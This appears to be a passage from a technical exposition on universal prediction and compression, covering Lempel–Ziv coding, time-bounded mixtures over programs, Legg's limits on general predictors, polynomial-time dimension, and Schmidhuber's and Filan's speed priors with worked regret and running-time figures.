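Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel took a different approach that uses no explicit probabilities. Their second algorithm, LZ78, published in 1978, cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest piece not already on the list. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (2025) splits the example string abbabaabbaaabaa into a, b, ba, baa, bb, aa, ab and aa. The last phrase repeats an earlier one only because the string ends there.

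Removing the last symbol of a phrase leaves either nothing or an earlier phrase. The encoder therefore sends the number of that earlier phrase, or 0 if nothing is left, followed by the last symbol. For the i-th phrase, this number ranges from 0 to i − 1, so a simple code uses log i bits, rounded up, plus one bit for the symbol.

| Phrase | Earlier phrase | New symbol | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a | 0 | a | 1 |
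| 2: b | 0 | b | 2 |
| 3: ba | 2 | a | 3 |
| 4: baa | 3 | a | 3 |
| 5: bb | 2 | b | 4 |
| 6: aa | 1 | a | 4 |
| 7: ab | 1 | b | 4 |
| 8: aa | 1 | a | 4 |

The total is 25 bits, while the uncompressed string takes only 15. The method saves bits only once the phrases become longer than the references to them. With c phrases, the code length is roughly c log c bits, so a repetitive string compresses well because it splits into a few long phrases.

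Lempel–Ziv coding is fast because its phrases form a tree and the encoder moves one branch down it per symbol. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, lists GIF, PNG and ZIP among the formats that use some version of it. Lempel–Ziv coding also counts as prediction, since a code that uses b bits for a string in effect assigns that string probability 2^−b. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, build a predictor directly on the phrases and prove that its fraction of wrong guesses approaches that of the best finite-state predictor.

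Copying old text can replace estimating probabilities, and Willems explains why with a simpler scheme, close to the first Lempel–Ziv algorithm of 1977. The encoder cuts the data into blocks of L bits and, for each block, sends the distance back to its previous occurrence. By a theorem that Mark Kac proved in 1947, a block of probability p recurs after 1/p positions on average. Sending the distance therefore takes about log(1/p) bits, which is the log loss of a predictor that knows p, although the encoder never estimates p. The scheme also uses log(L+1) bits per block, rounded up, to state how many digits the distance has. With blocks of 20 bits, it needs a memory of about a million symbols, and this overhead is 0.25 bits per symbol. With blocks of 30 bits, the memory grows to about a billion symbols, and the overhead falls only to 0.17.

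### What Lempel–Ziv coding guarantees

Roughly, a source is *stationary* if its statistics stay the same over time, and *ergodic* if they can be learned from a single long sample. For every stationary ergodic source, the number of bits LZ78 uses per symbol converges with probability 1 to the *entropy rate*, the lowest long-run average that any code can achieve. According to Willems and colleagues, context-tree weighting with unlimited depth also reaches the entropy rate of every such source.

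The other guarantee does not assume that a random source generated the string. A *finite-state encoder* has a fixed number of states. At each step it reads a symbol, outputs zero or more bits, and moves to its next state. Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding*, define the compressibility of an infinite string as the best compression ratio that such encoders can achieve on it in the long run. LZ78 achieves that ratio on every infinite string, even though the encoders it is compared with may be designed for that particular string.

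Finite-state machines can track patterns that no tree of finite depth represents exactly. For example, if a source always produces 1s in runs of even length, predicting the next symbol requires knowing whether the current run is odd or even so far. A machine can track this with one bit of memory, but a tree of finite depth can't always determine it, because the run may be longer than any fixed context.

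EPFL's *Notes on the Lempel-Ziv Algorithm* (2023) prove the finite-state guarantee by counting. Suppose the string is cut into m distinct pieces, where m is as large as possible. An encoder's state before a piece, its state after it and its output in between must together determine the piece. An encoder with s states has s² pairs of states, so it can produce the same output for at most s² pieces. Since there are few short binary strings, most outputs must be long, and their total length is at least m log(m/8s²) bits. For binary data, the notes show that LZ78 outputs at most m log(4m) bits.

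The gap between these two bounds is m(5 + 2 log s) bits, a constant number per piece. It goes to zero as a share of the string only because the pieces get longer, which happens very slowly. A string of a million bits can have about 71,000 distinct pieces averaging 14 bits, and at a billion bits the average can still be only 23. Against an encoder with 1,024 states, the gap is 25 bits per piece, so even at a billion bits the proof can allow an excess of more than one bit per symbol, a guarantee that an uncompressed file would also satisfy.

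LZ78 also converges slowly. It splits a run of a million 1s into 1,414 phrases (1, 11, 111 and so on), and the code in the table above uses 14,921 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator's loss on the same run is 10.8 bits. In general, LZ78's excess code length per symbol shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, whereas that of context-tree weighting on a tree source shrinks as (log n)/n. According to Merhav, covering a wider class of sources generally means slower convergence.

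LZ78's list of phrases keeps growing, so it is not a finite-state encoder. Merhav points out that the number of states it needs for a string of length n is exponential in n, while the lower bound for the finite-state encoders it is compared with assumes far fewer than n states. The mismatch disappears if one restarts the algorithm after every k symbols and lets k grow only after n has gone to infinity. The order of the limits matters because a machine with enough states could store one particular string and represent it by a single bit.

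### A simple string that Lempel–Ziv coding cannot compress

Goldberg and colleagues give an example of a string that LZ78 cannot compress, however long it runs: the binary integers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another. A program of a few lines prints this string, so Solomonoff's predictor has a bounded total loss on it, even though the string is infinite.

The phrases in the parse are exactly the integers, because each integer is new when it comes up and removing its last digit leaves a smaller integer that is already on the list. By the time the k-digit integers come up, there are at least 2^(k−1) earlier phrases, so a reference to one takes at least k−1 bits. With the new digit, each k-digit integer takes at least k bits. The integers up to 1,023 fill 9,218 bits, and the code in the table above encodes them in 10,241. For the first 2^20 integers, about a million, the output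 is still 5 percent longer than the input, and the ratio of output length to input length approaches 1 from above.

Context-tree weighting with bounded depth does no better in the long run. In this string, every block of a given length eventually occurs as often as it would in coin tosses, so no fixed number of preceding bits helps predict the next bit. Merhav discusses a closely related string that lists all binary strings in order of length, and notes that no finite-state encoder can compress it.

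The program that prints the integers also runs fast, so a source that gives the resulting string probability 1 is evaluable. Both predictors have unbounded regret against this source. The string is simple by any ordinary standard, whereas Putnam's argument relies on a source designed to defeat one particular predictor.

Other fast compressors fail on different strings. *A Normal Sequence Compressed by PPM\* but not by Lempel-Ziv 78* (2020) constructs another listing of all binary strings, on which LZ78 needs a full bit per symbol while PPM\*, a practical compressor that predicts from long earlier matches, needs almost none. *Polylog space compression, pushdown compression, and Lempel-Ziv are incomparable* (2009) compares LZ78 with finite-state machines with a stack, and with compressors whose memory grows only as a power of log n. For any two of these three methods, each compresses some string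 better than the other does. LZ78 does better, for example, when a few random strings recur, because it can store them and refer to them later.

### Why arbitrary programs do not factor

Context-tree weighting takes little computation because the counts at a context depend only on the data. Every tree with the context 10 as a leaf uses the same two counts, how often a 0 and how often a 1 followed 10, so the algorithm computes them once for all those trees. The probability a tree assigns to the data is a product of such shared factors. The tree's weight is also a product, with a factor of ½ for each decision to split or stop. The distributive law applies only because both the probability and the weight factor in this way. LZ78 does not compute a mixture, but its guarantee also depends on a quantity common to all its competitors, the number of distinct pieces in the string, which limits how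 much any finite-state encoder can compress it.

This sharing already fails for finite-state machines in general. A machine with ten states and binary input can have any of 10^20 next-state tables. The whole table determines which bits are seen in state 3, so counts gathered for one machine are usually useless for another.

Programs share even less, because changing one instruction can change everything a program does afterwards, and the probability it gives to a string need not split into factors that other programs also use. Nobody has found a recursion for arbitrary programs like the one for trees, and the obvious alternative is to run them one by one. Context-tree weighting mixes the 2^150 trees of depth 8 with nine updates per symbol, whereas a computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need more than 10^19 years to run 2^150 programs for one step each.

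## All programs within a fixed time budget

The direct mixture runs every program of at most L bits for at most t steps per symbol. Each program receives the symbols so far and prints a fraction between 0 and 1, its probability that the next symbol is a 1. If it prints no such fraction within t steps, its prediction counts as 1/2. Every string of at most L bits therefore defines a source, even if it isn't a valid program.

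There are 2^(L+1) − 1 such strings, so each can have weight 2^−(L+1). The regret against any one of them is then at most L+1 bits on every sequence. For each new symbol, the mixture runs all the programs, averages their predictions and adjusts their weights, which takes about 2^(L+1)·t steps. Raising L by one adds one bit to the regret bound and doubles the running time. Doubling t also doubles the running time but leaves the regret bound unchanged. The figures below are for t equal to one million.

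| | L = 20 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2.1 million | 4 × 10^90 |
| Regret bound | 21 bits | 301 bits |
| Steps per symbol | 2.1 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^96 |
| Time per symbol at 10^18 steps per second | 2 microseconds | 10^71 years |

A regret of 301 bits adds only 38 bytes to a compressed file of any size, so the only difficulty is the running time. A 300-bit limit leaves very little room for a program. Plain text takes 8 bits per character, so 300 bits hold 37 characters. The formula (b+.5)/(n+1) for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator uses 12 of them, and the program also needs code to count the symbols. A specially designed language could give this estimator a 20-bit code, but only about two million programs can have codes that short.

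If t is constant, a program that starts afresh at every symbol can read at most t past symbols. With t at one million, for example, it cannot count all the 1s in a sequence longer than a million symbols. One remedy is to let each program keep its working memory from one symbol to the next, which requires storing 2^(L+1) memories for the mixture. Another is to let t grow with the sequence, for example as n². For any fixed L, the mixture then runs in polynomial time, because 2^(L+1) is a constant.

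### Longer programs for longer sequences

L can grow too, provided it grows slowly, as Vladimir Vovk showed in a 1989 theorem that Filan and colleagues report. A source is *(α,γ)-simple* if there is a fixed, possibly infinite, string of program bits from which a universal computer can work out the probability of any x of length n in at most γ(n) steps, reading at most α(n) of the bits. If α grows like log n, γ is a polynomial, and both are easy to compute, then by Vovk's theorem a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every (α,γ)-simple source.

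If α(n) is c·log n, the program string has only n^c possible beginnings, few enough for a mixture to run them all. Choosing the program bits by fair coin tosses gives each beginning a weight of n^−c, so the regret is at most c·log n bits. Predicting each symbol takes about n^c·γ(n) steps. With c = 1 and γ(n) = n², the regret after a million symbols is at most 20 bits, and predicting the millionth symbol takes about 10^18 steps, or one second on the computer in the table. With c = 2, that prediction takes 12 days.

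An infinite program string can describe more than any finite program. For example, its bits could be the binary digits of a coin's bias, with the source using only the digits it has read so far. With c = 1, the source has read 20 digits after a million symbols, twice the ½ log n digits that the data can determine.

One has to choose both limits in advance. When α(n) is log n, a source whose first symbols depend on all 40 bits of some program falls outside the class, because the source is not allowed to read its fortieth bit until after 2^40 symbols, about a trillion. Setting α(n) to 40 + log n admits the source from the start but multiplies the running time by 2^40. The predictor still runs in polynomial time, since the definition ignores constant factors, but it is as impractical as the direct mixture with L = 40. Filan and colleagues point out that the predictor fails for many polynomials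 larger than γ, and they regard the choice among them as arbitrary. They prefer to weight programs by running time, which avoids a fixed limit but makes the predictor much slower.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

No construction could remove the limit on γ and still run in polynomial time. The proof is Putnam's construction with a bound on running time added. Let P be any predictor that needs at most p(n) steps to predict the next symbol after n symbols, where p is a nondecreasing polynomial. A sequence that defeats P always continues with the symbol P gives the lower probability, or with a 1 if the two probabilities are equal, so P loses at least 1 bit on every symbol.

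The source that gives probability 1 to this sequence is evaluable. To evaluate a string x of length n, a program generates the first n symbols of the sequence and prints 1 if they match x and 0 if they don't. Generating the symbols takes n runs of P, each of at most p(n) steps, plus a comparison each time, so the total is little more than n·p(n) steps, which is again a polynomial. P's regret against this source is at least n bits, so P does no better than a predictor that always answers 1/2.

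The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. For the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator it begins like this.

| Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Next symbol | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 5/8 | 0 | 1.415 |

The pattern continues as 101010. A context tree of depth one soon predicts it almost perfectly. But applying the same procedure to context-tree weighting produces another sequence, on which that method loses at least 1 bit per symbol.

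According to Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, randomized predictors do no better than deterministic ones. The program that builds the sequence can simulate such a predictor to closely estimate each probability, and the predictor is then right hardly more than half the time. But going through every possible outcome of the predictor's coin tosses can take exponential time. A polynomial-time program would have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so it would need its own coin tosses.

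The program that defeats a predictor takes slightly longer than the predictor, because it has to run the predictor and then compare two numbers. The argument therefore shows only that a predictor cannot cover every source with a time limit slightly higher than its own. A slow predictor can still cover all faster sources, as the direct mixture does. For L = 20 and t at one million, the program that defeats the mixture has to run the mixture, which takes 2.1 × 10^12 steps per symbol. This is two million times the time limit for the class, so the mixture's guarantee does not cover that program. Pseudorandom sequences are relevant to the harder question of whether a predictor has to be so much slower than the sources it covers.

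### How long a general predictor must be

Legg applies the same argument to the length of programs instead of their running time. His predictors output one next symbol at a time, and they succeed on a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes. They may use any amount of time and data. For any predictor of k bits, a program of k + c bits prints a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong, where c is the length of the code that runs the predictor and reverses its answers. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence that a program of at most n bits can print must therefore have at least n − c bits.

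A simple predictor can still succeed on some complex sequences. For example, the rule "always predict 0" succeeds on any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg's theorem is about predictors that cover *all* sequences up to a given complexity.

The bound is nearly tight, since Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that covers them all. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and copies one whose output matches the data. A program may print some symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the predictor has no way to determine how long to wait from the output alone. Legg's predictor therefore stores the number of programs that print infinite sequences. Once that many programs have printed enough symbols, it can stop waiting for the others. No algorithm can compute this number from n in general, and storing it takes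 up to n + 1 bits.

The direct mixture's program consists of a simulator and the values of L and t. Writing down an L of one million takes only 20 bits, so a short program can cover every source in the class with a program of a million bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the class has a time limit. The mixture stops waiting after t steps, so it doesn't need Legg's stored number. The sequence that defeats the mixture also has a short program, but that program runs too long to be in the class.

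Legg gives a version of this with no fixed limit on program length. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the next symbol from the first one whose output matches the data. It eventually succeeds on any sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. At n = 100 it needs about 6 × 10^60 steps for one prediction. It can also make one mistake for every program listed before the right one, which for a 20-bit program could mean two million mistakes. If the right program stays within the time limit, the mixture with L = 20 makes at most 21 mistakes on the same sequence, because each mistake adds at least 1 bit to its loss and the total loss is at most 21 bits.

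Legg also proves that for any consistent formal system that can express the relevant statements, there is some m beyond which the system cannot identify general predictors. For any n above m, it cannot prove that any particular predictor covers all sequences with programs of up to n bits. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's theorem that such predictors must be long. He estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable systems.

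From these results he concludes that no elegant computable theory of prediction exists. This conclusion applies to sequences that may take any amount of time to compute. If the sources have a time limit, the direct mixture is short and its guarantee takes a few lines to prove, so its running time is the only obstacle.

### Log loss as a dimension

By the diagonal argument, the worst-case loss over all polynomial-time sources is 1 bit per symbol. A polynomial-time predictor can often do better on smaller sets of sequences. *Effective Strong Dimension, Algorithmic Information, and Computational Complexity* defines a predictor's log-loss rate on an infinite sequence as the limit of its loss per symbol or, if there is no limit, the lowest level to which the loss per symbol keeps returning. The *log-loss unpredictability* of a set is the lowest rate that polynomial-time predictors can guarantee,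 or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, on every sequence in the set.

John Hitchcock proved in *Fractal dimension and logarithmic loss unpredictability* (2003) that this number equals the set's *polynomial-time dimension*. Jack Lutz had defined this dimension in *Dimension in Complexity Classes* by adapting Hausdorff dimension, which measures the size of fractals, to sets of binary sequences.

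Lutz defines the dimension of a set of sequences using a betting game. Before each bit, a gambler divides all her money between bets on 0 and 1. She loses the money on the wrong symbol, and the money on the right one is multiplied by 2^s. At s = 1 it doubles and the game is fair, while for smaller s the odds are against her. The dimension of the set is the lowest value of s above which some polynomial-time strategy makes unlimited money on every sequence in the set.

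Suppose the gambler divides her money in proportion to the probabilities of a predictor P. Starting from one unit, she has 2^(sn)·P(x) after n bits, and the logarithm of this is sn minus the log loss. Her winnings are therefore unlimited if the loss per bit falls to some fixed level below s infinitely often. Conversely, any betting strategy defines a predictor whose probabilities are the proportions in which the strategy divides the money.

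The set of sequences in which every second bit is 0 and the other bits can be anything has dimension 1/2. A predictor that uses this pattern loses nothing on the fixed bits and 1 bit on each free bit, so its loss rate is 1/2. A gambler who uses the same pattern multiplies her money by 2^s on each fixed bit and by 2^(s−1) on each free bit, so her money grows when s is above 1/2 and shrinks when s is below it. For example, she gains 15 percent on every pair of bits at s = 0.6 and loses 13 percent at s = 0.4.

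Dimension also gives another way to state the diagonal argument. The class E contains the sequences whose nth bit can be computed in time polynomial in n. Hitchcock, Lutz and Mayordomo (2005), in their survey *The Fractal Geometry of Complexity Classes*, give its dimension as 1, so no polynomial-time predictor guarantees a rate below 1 on all of E. Lutz proves a counterpart for gamblers. For any strategy, any history and any s up to 1, there is a continuation of any desired length on which the strategy never gets ahead. The same survey also gives an example of a slower predictor covering faster sources. The class P, which contains the sequences whose nth bit can be computed in time polynomial in *log n*, has dimension 0 for gamblers who may use somewhat more than polynomial time in n.

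Dimension is too coarse a benchmark. Regrets of 20 bits and √n bits both vanish when divided by n as n goes to infinity, and so does the loss from waiting a trillion symbols for a 40-bit program. Dimension is also lenient because it uses the lowest level that the loss per symbol keeps returning to, so a predictor can do badly for most of a sequence and still have a low rate. *Effective Strong Dimension, Algorithmic Information, and Computational Complexity* therefore adds a stricter version that uses the highest such level, and proves the corresponding equality with log loss.

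Log loss is also code length, so dimension should have a counterpart in compression. López-Valdés and Mayordomo prove in *Dimension is compression* that it does if the compressor runs in polynomial time. If only decompression has to be fast, the compressed file can be any program that prints the sequence in polynomial time, however hard that program is to find. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) show in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* that, if one-way functions exist, the resulting compression rate differs from the dimension for some sequences, by nearly 1 bit per symbol in the extreme case. The corresponding measures are always equal when time is unlimited, or when there is a polynomial limit on memory instead of time.

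In the extreme case, a program of perhaps 0.01n bits prints the first n symbols quickly, but every polynomial-time predictor loses almost 1 bit per symbol. The direct mixture could predict those symbols because its regret bound depends only on the program's length. For 10,000 symbols and a 100-bit program, it would lose at most 101 bits in total, but it would have to run 2.5 × 10^30 programs for each symbol.

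## Speed priors

A mixture over all programs needs no time limit if slow programs carry less weight. Solomonoff's predictor gives a program of K bits the weight 2^−K, however long the program runs. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a computable alternative that also takes running time into account. He assumes that a machine with limited time computed the data. In *The New AI* (2003), he expresses this assumption as the postulate that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps should be at most a constant divided by t.

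In 2016, Filan and colleagues gave the first proofs of how well a speed prior predicts and introduced a variant that handles random sources.

### Levin complexity and the FAST procedure

The programs here run on a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output symbol by symbol. A program p *computes* x if the computer has read exactly the bits of p by the time it has printed x. Let |p| be the length of p in bits and t(p,x) the number of steps p takes to print x. The *Levin complexity* of x is

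Kt(x) = the minimum over all programs p for x of |p| + log t(p,x).

Adding one bit to a program's length counts as much as doubling its running time. For both a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps and a 15-bit program that takes 31 steps, the length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is just under 20.

A procedure called FAST runs all programs in order of this cost. In phase i, it runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits. In phase 20, for example, it divides the steps as follows:

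| Program length | Number of programs | Steps for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 32 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1 |

In phase 20, the programs of each length get 2^20 steps in total, so the phase takes 20 × 2^20 steps, or about 21 million. Filan and colleagues give the total for the first k phases as 2^(k+1)(k−1) + 2, which is about 40 million for k = 20, so starting over in every phase only about doubles the work. A program p finishes printing x in phase i exactly when |p| + log t(p,x) is at most i, so x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up.

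### Two ways to weight a program

Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, gives phase i the weight 2^−i. Within a phase, each program that finishes printing x contributes 2^−|p|:

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i · (the sum of 2^−|p| over the programs that compute x in phase i).

A program that finishes in one phase also finishes in every later one. If its first phase is i, the phase weights add up to 2^−i + 2^−(i+1) + …, which is 2 · 2^−i. Since i is |p| + log t(p,x) rounded up, this sum lies between 2^−|p|/t(p,x) and twice that. Multiplying by the program's own factor of 2^−|p| gives, to within a factor of two,

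S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|)/t(p,x),

where the sum is over all programs that compute x. The length counts twice.

The double counting is easier to see in a random procedure that Schmidhuber calls GUESS. It starts with an allowance of one step and runs a program while choosing the program's bits by fair coin tosses. Each new bit halves the allowance. When the program exceeds its allowance, another toss either doubles the allowance or ends the run. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. For a program p to produce such an output, the tosses must give its |p| bits, which has probability 2^−|p|. The procedure must also double the allowance |p| + log t(p,x) times, with |p| of those doublings needed to offset the halvings.

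Filan and colleagues count the length only once. Their prior is

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p|/t(p,x),

which is the sum for Solomonoff's M with each term divided by the running time. Suppose two programs print the same sequence. Program A has 100 bits and takes n² steps for n symbols, while B has 120 bits and takes n steps. The table gives minus the logarithm of each program's weight, in bits.

| | A, n = 10^6 | B, n = 10^6 | A, n = 10^12 | B, n = 10^12 |
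|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| S_Kt | 139.9 | 139.9 | 179.7 | 159.9 |
| S_Fast | 239.9 | 259.9 | 279.7 | 279.9 |

The faster program catches up after a million symbols under S_Kt, but only after a trillion under S_Fast. Halving the running time offsets an extra bit of program length under S_Kt, whereas S_Fast requires a fourfold speed-up. The original speed prior, S_Fast, therefore emphasizes program length relative to speed more than its successor, S_Kt, does.

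Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate. If no program computes a given beginning of a sequence within t steps, each program p for that beginning has weight less than 2^−|p|/t in S_Kt. For the programs that compute the shortest such beginnings, the numbers 2^−|p| add up to at most 1, so the total probability is at most 1/t. Under both priors, the share of slow programs also vanishes as the sequence gets longer. If a program p prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, the combined weight in S_Kt of all programs that take more than g(n) steps is at most 2^|p|·f(n)/g(n) times the weight of p. This factor goes to zero whenever g grows faster than f. Filan and colleagues know of no other distributions with both properties.

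### The bound for S_Kt

If a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence x in f(n) steps, one term of the sum gives S_Kt(x) ≥ 2^−|p|/f(n), so the log loss is at most |p| + log f(n). For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, this is 140 bits after a million symbols and 160 after a billion. A predictor that always guesses the more probable symbol makes at most 139 mistakes in the first million, because each mistake adds at least 1 bit to the loss. Unlike the bound for M, this one grows with n, but only logarithmically when the running time is polynomial. It holds for every program and every polynomial running time at once, whereas Vovk's predictor must be given limits on both in advance.

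The proof is harder for random sources because each term in the sum belongs to a program that prints one fixed string. Let Q be an evaluable source. The proof takes four steps to find one good program for each string x that Q can produce.

1. *Build a decoder.* Write a program that contains the code for Q and an arithmetic decoder, and let c be its length. Append the codeword for x, which has at most 2 − log Q(x) bits. The whole program then has at most c + 2 − log Q(x) bits.
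2. *Bound its running time.* Before each symbol, the decoder has to split its current interval, which means evaluating Q on the two possible continuations. For n symbols this takes 2n evaluations, each in polynomial time. Reading the codeword and comparing intervals takes time proportional to the codeword's length. That length is also at most polynomial. If Q(x) is positive, it is a fraction whose denominator a polynomial-time program can print, so −log Q(x) cannot exceed the number of binary digits in that denominator.
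3. *Insert the program into the sum.* If the total time is T(n), this single program gives S_Kt(x) ≥ 2^−(c+2)·Q(x)/T(n).
4. *Take logarithms.* The regret against Q is at most c + 2 + log T(n), which is O(log n) because T is a polynomial.

This gives dominance up to a polynomial factor. If a universal computer has to simulate a decoder written for a different kind of machine, T(n) is raised to some fixed power, which only multiplies the logarithm by a constant. Suppose the decoder and the code for Q take 200 bits, and each evaluation takes n² steps. The 2n evaluations then take at most 2n³ steps, and the regret is at most 263 bits after a million symbols and 293 after a billion. The bound does not depend on the entropy of the source.

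For predictors that guess symbols, the earlier general bound limits the expected number of excess mistakes to 2D + 2√(LD), where D is now O(log n) and L is the number of mistakes a predictor that knows Q makes. Since L is at most n, the excess is O(√(n log n)). In the example, D is 263 bits, or 182 nats. If the more likely symbol always has probability 3/4, L is 250,000 after a million symbols, and the bound is 13,900 extra mistakes.

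*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a much better bound for such sources. If the true probability of the next symbol always differs from 1/2 by at least ε, the expected excess is at most D/ε. With ε = 1/4, the bound is about 730 mistakes. The square root is needed only for sources that are sometimes close to a fair coin, where a tiny error in the probabilities can change the guess.

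### Sources that can only be estimated

Some simple sources are not evaluable in the strict sense. For example, a coin with bias 1/√2 gives most strings an irrational probability, which no program can print as a fraction. Filan and colleagues therefore require only that a source be *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that some function computable in polynomial time agrees with it up to a constant factor on every string. Their theorem also requires this function to be almost a source, in that its values for x0 and x1 never add up to more than its value for x.

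For the coin, the estimate can use more digits of 1/√2 as the sequence goes on, so that the relative error at symbol t is below 1/t². Together, these errors change the probability of the whole string by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. This adds at most a constant number of bits to the regret, so the bound remains O(log n).

### Missing probability

Like M, S_Kt assigns the strings of a given length probabilities that sum to less than 1, but its sum is much smaller. Leike observes that S_Kt(x) is at most M(x)/n for a string x of length n, because printing n symbols takes at least n steps. The probabilities of all strings of length n therefore sum to at most 1/n. For a million symbols, this makes the average regret against any source at least about 20 bits.

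A predictor can recover the missing probability by rescaling its two probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. This never increases the loss or changes which symbol is more probable.

### What S_Kt eventually learns

A regret of O(log n) is a weaker guarantee than a bounded regret. Suppose a source always prints 1, and a predictor gives the 1 a probability of 1/2 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and probability 1 everywhere else. Its regret after a million symbols is only 20 bits, but it never stops making bad predictions, although they become rarer. Leike discusses an example of this kind in which the regret can grow as slowly as one likes.

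Leike describes the difference using three notions of *merging*, the convergence of a predictor's beliefs to the true probabilities. All three hold with probability 1 under the source.

- *Strong merging* covers every event, including events that depend on the infinite future, such as whether the long-run share of 1s is at most one half.
- *Weak merging* covers only events within the next few symbols.
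- *Almost weak merging* also covers the next few symbols, but allows errors at a vanishing share of positions.

M merges strongly with every computable source. Leike proves that S_Kt merges almost weakly with every source estimable in polynomial time. The summary of his chapter omits "almost", but the proof supports only the weaker statement.

Almost weak merging follows whenever the factor in the dominance bound grows more slowly than exponentially. Filan and colleagues point out that an exponential factor would be useless. The fair-coin distribution gives every string of length n the probability 2^−n, so it dominates every source up to a factor of 2^n, even though its predictions ignore the data.

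### Why the proof fails for S_Fast

If a program p prints a sequence in f(n) steps, S_Fast loses at most 2|p| + log f(n) bits on that sequence. For the 100-bit program in the example, this raises the bound from 140 bits to 240. The guarantee is still good, because counting the program's length twice only doubles a term that doesn't grow with n.

For a random source, the length of the program is not a constant, because the program includes the codeword for x. Its weight in S_Fast contains the factor 2^(−2|p|), and since |p| is about c − log Q(x), the source's probability appears squared:

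S_Fast(x) ≥ 2^−2(c+2)·Q(x)²/T(n).

The resulting regret bound is 2(c+2) + log T(n) − log Q(x). The last term is the source's own log loss, which averages to its entropy. For n flips of a fair coin, this is n bits, so the bound allows an extra loss of one bit per symbol.

Other programs also print x, but their combined weight doesn't make up the difference, at least for the log loss. A sum of squares is at most the square of the sum, so S_Fast(x) is at most 2M(x)². The average of M(x)/Q(x) under the source Q is at most 1, so M(x) exceeds 1,024 times Q(x) with a probability of less than one in a thousand. On all other strings, the log loss of S_Fast is at least twice that of Q, minus 21 bits. On a million coin tosses, S_Fast loses about two million bits.

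Much of this loss again comes from missing probability. If S_Fast squared the probabilities at every step, a coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/4 would get the predictions 9/16 and 1/16. Rescaled, these are 0.9 and 0.1. The predictor would still always guess the more likely symbol, but it would be overconfident and lose an extra 0.13 bits per symbol. The bounds on whole strings do not show that individual predictions follow this pattern, so how many mistakes S_Fast makes on random sources is unknown. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast does not have the guarantee they proved for S_Kt. Schmidhuber's claim of near-optimal loss requires the data to come from a distribution that S_Fast dominates, such as the speed prior of a different computer.

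### Running times

We can approximate both priors to any desired accuracy by running FAST for long enough and adding up the contributions of the programs that finish.

Everything found after phase k adds at most 2^−k to S_Fast(x), so the procedure can stop once 2^−k is a small fraction of S_Fast(x). If x has n symbols, a program that copies x from its own bits has slightly more than n bits, so S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^−2n. About 2n phases are enough, and they take 2^2n times a polynomial in n steps. For 100 symbols, this is more than 10^60 steps.

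S_Kt has a much heavier tail. A program of k + 1 bits needs at least k + 1 steps to read its own bits, but may need no more. There are 2^(k+1) such programs, each with a weight of up to 2^−(k+1)/(k+1), so together they could add 1/(k+1). The bound on what remains after k phases therefore shrinks only like 2/(k+1). Approximating S_Kt this way takes a number of phases exponential in n and a number of steps doubly exponential in n. Since all ten-bit strings together have at most 1/10 of the probability, some ten-bit string x has S_Kt(x) of at most 1/10,240. To approximate that value to within 50%, the procedure runs for more than 40,000 phases, and the last one alone takes more than 2^40,000 steps. S_Fast's tail stays small because of the same double penalty on length that spoils the bound for random sources.

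| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a sequence printed by p in f(n) steps | 2∣p∣ + log f(n) | ∣p∣ + log f(n) |
| Regret bound on random estimable sources | grows with the entropy | O(log n) |
| Time on an arbitrary string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation for all strings. If one did, the usual sequence constructed to defeat a predictor would be computable in polynomial time, and the prior's guarantee would cover a sequence built to defeat it. The polynomial in the last row of the table doesn't contradict this, because it depends on the program that generates the sequence, and no single polynomial works for all programs.

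For a fixed program p, the procedure's running time is proportional to n² log n, but the constant contains the factor 2^(2|p|), which is 2^200 for the 100-bit program. When n is one million, running this program directly takes 10^12 steps. FAST first completes it in phase 140, after about 2^148 steps. But the program contributes only about 2^−240 to S_Fast(x), and the programs still running in phase 140 could add far more. To bound their contribution, the procedure has to continue to about phase 240, which alone takes 240 × 2^240 steps, or 10^49 years at 10^18 steps per second.

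Prediction requires both S_Fast(x0) and S_Fast(x1), one of which is for the wrong continuation. A program for the wrong continuation can run p until it has printed n symbols and then print the wrong symbol, but it has to contain n. Filan and colleagues encode n in 2 log n bits, which the double penalty turns into a factor of n⁴. For n = 10^6, estimating the wrong symbol's probability can therefore take 10^24 times as long as estimating the right symbol's to the same relative accuracy.

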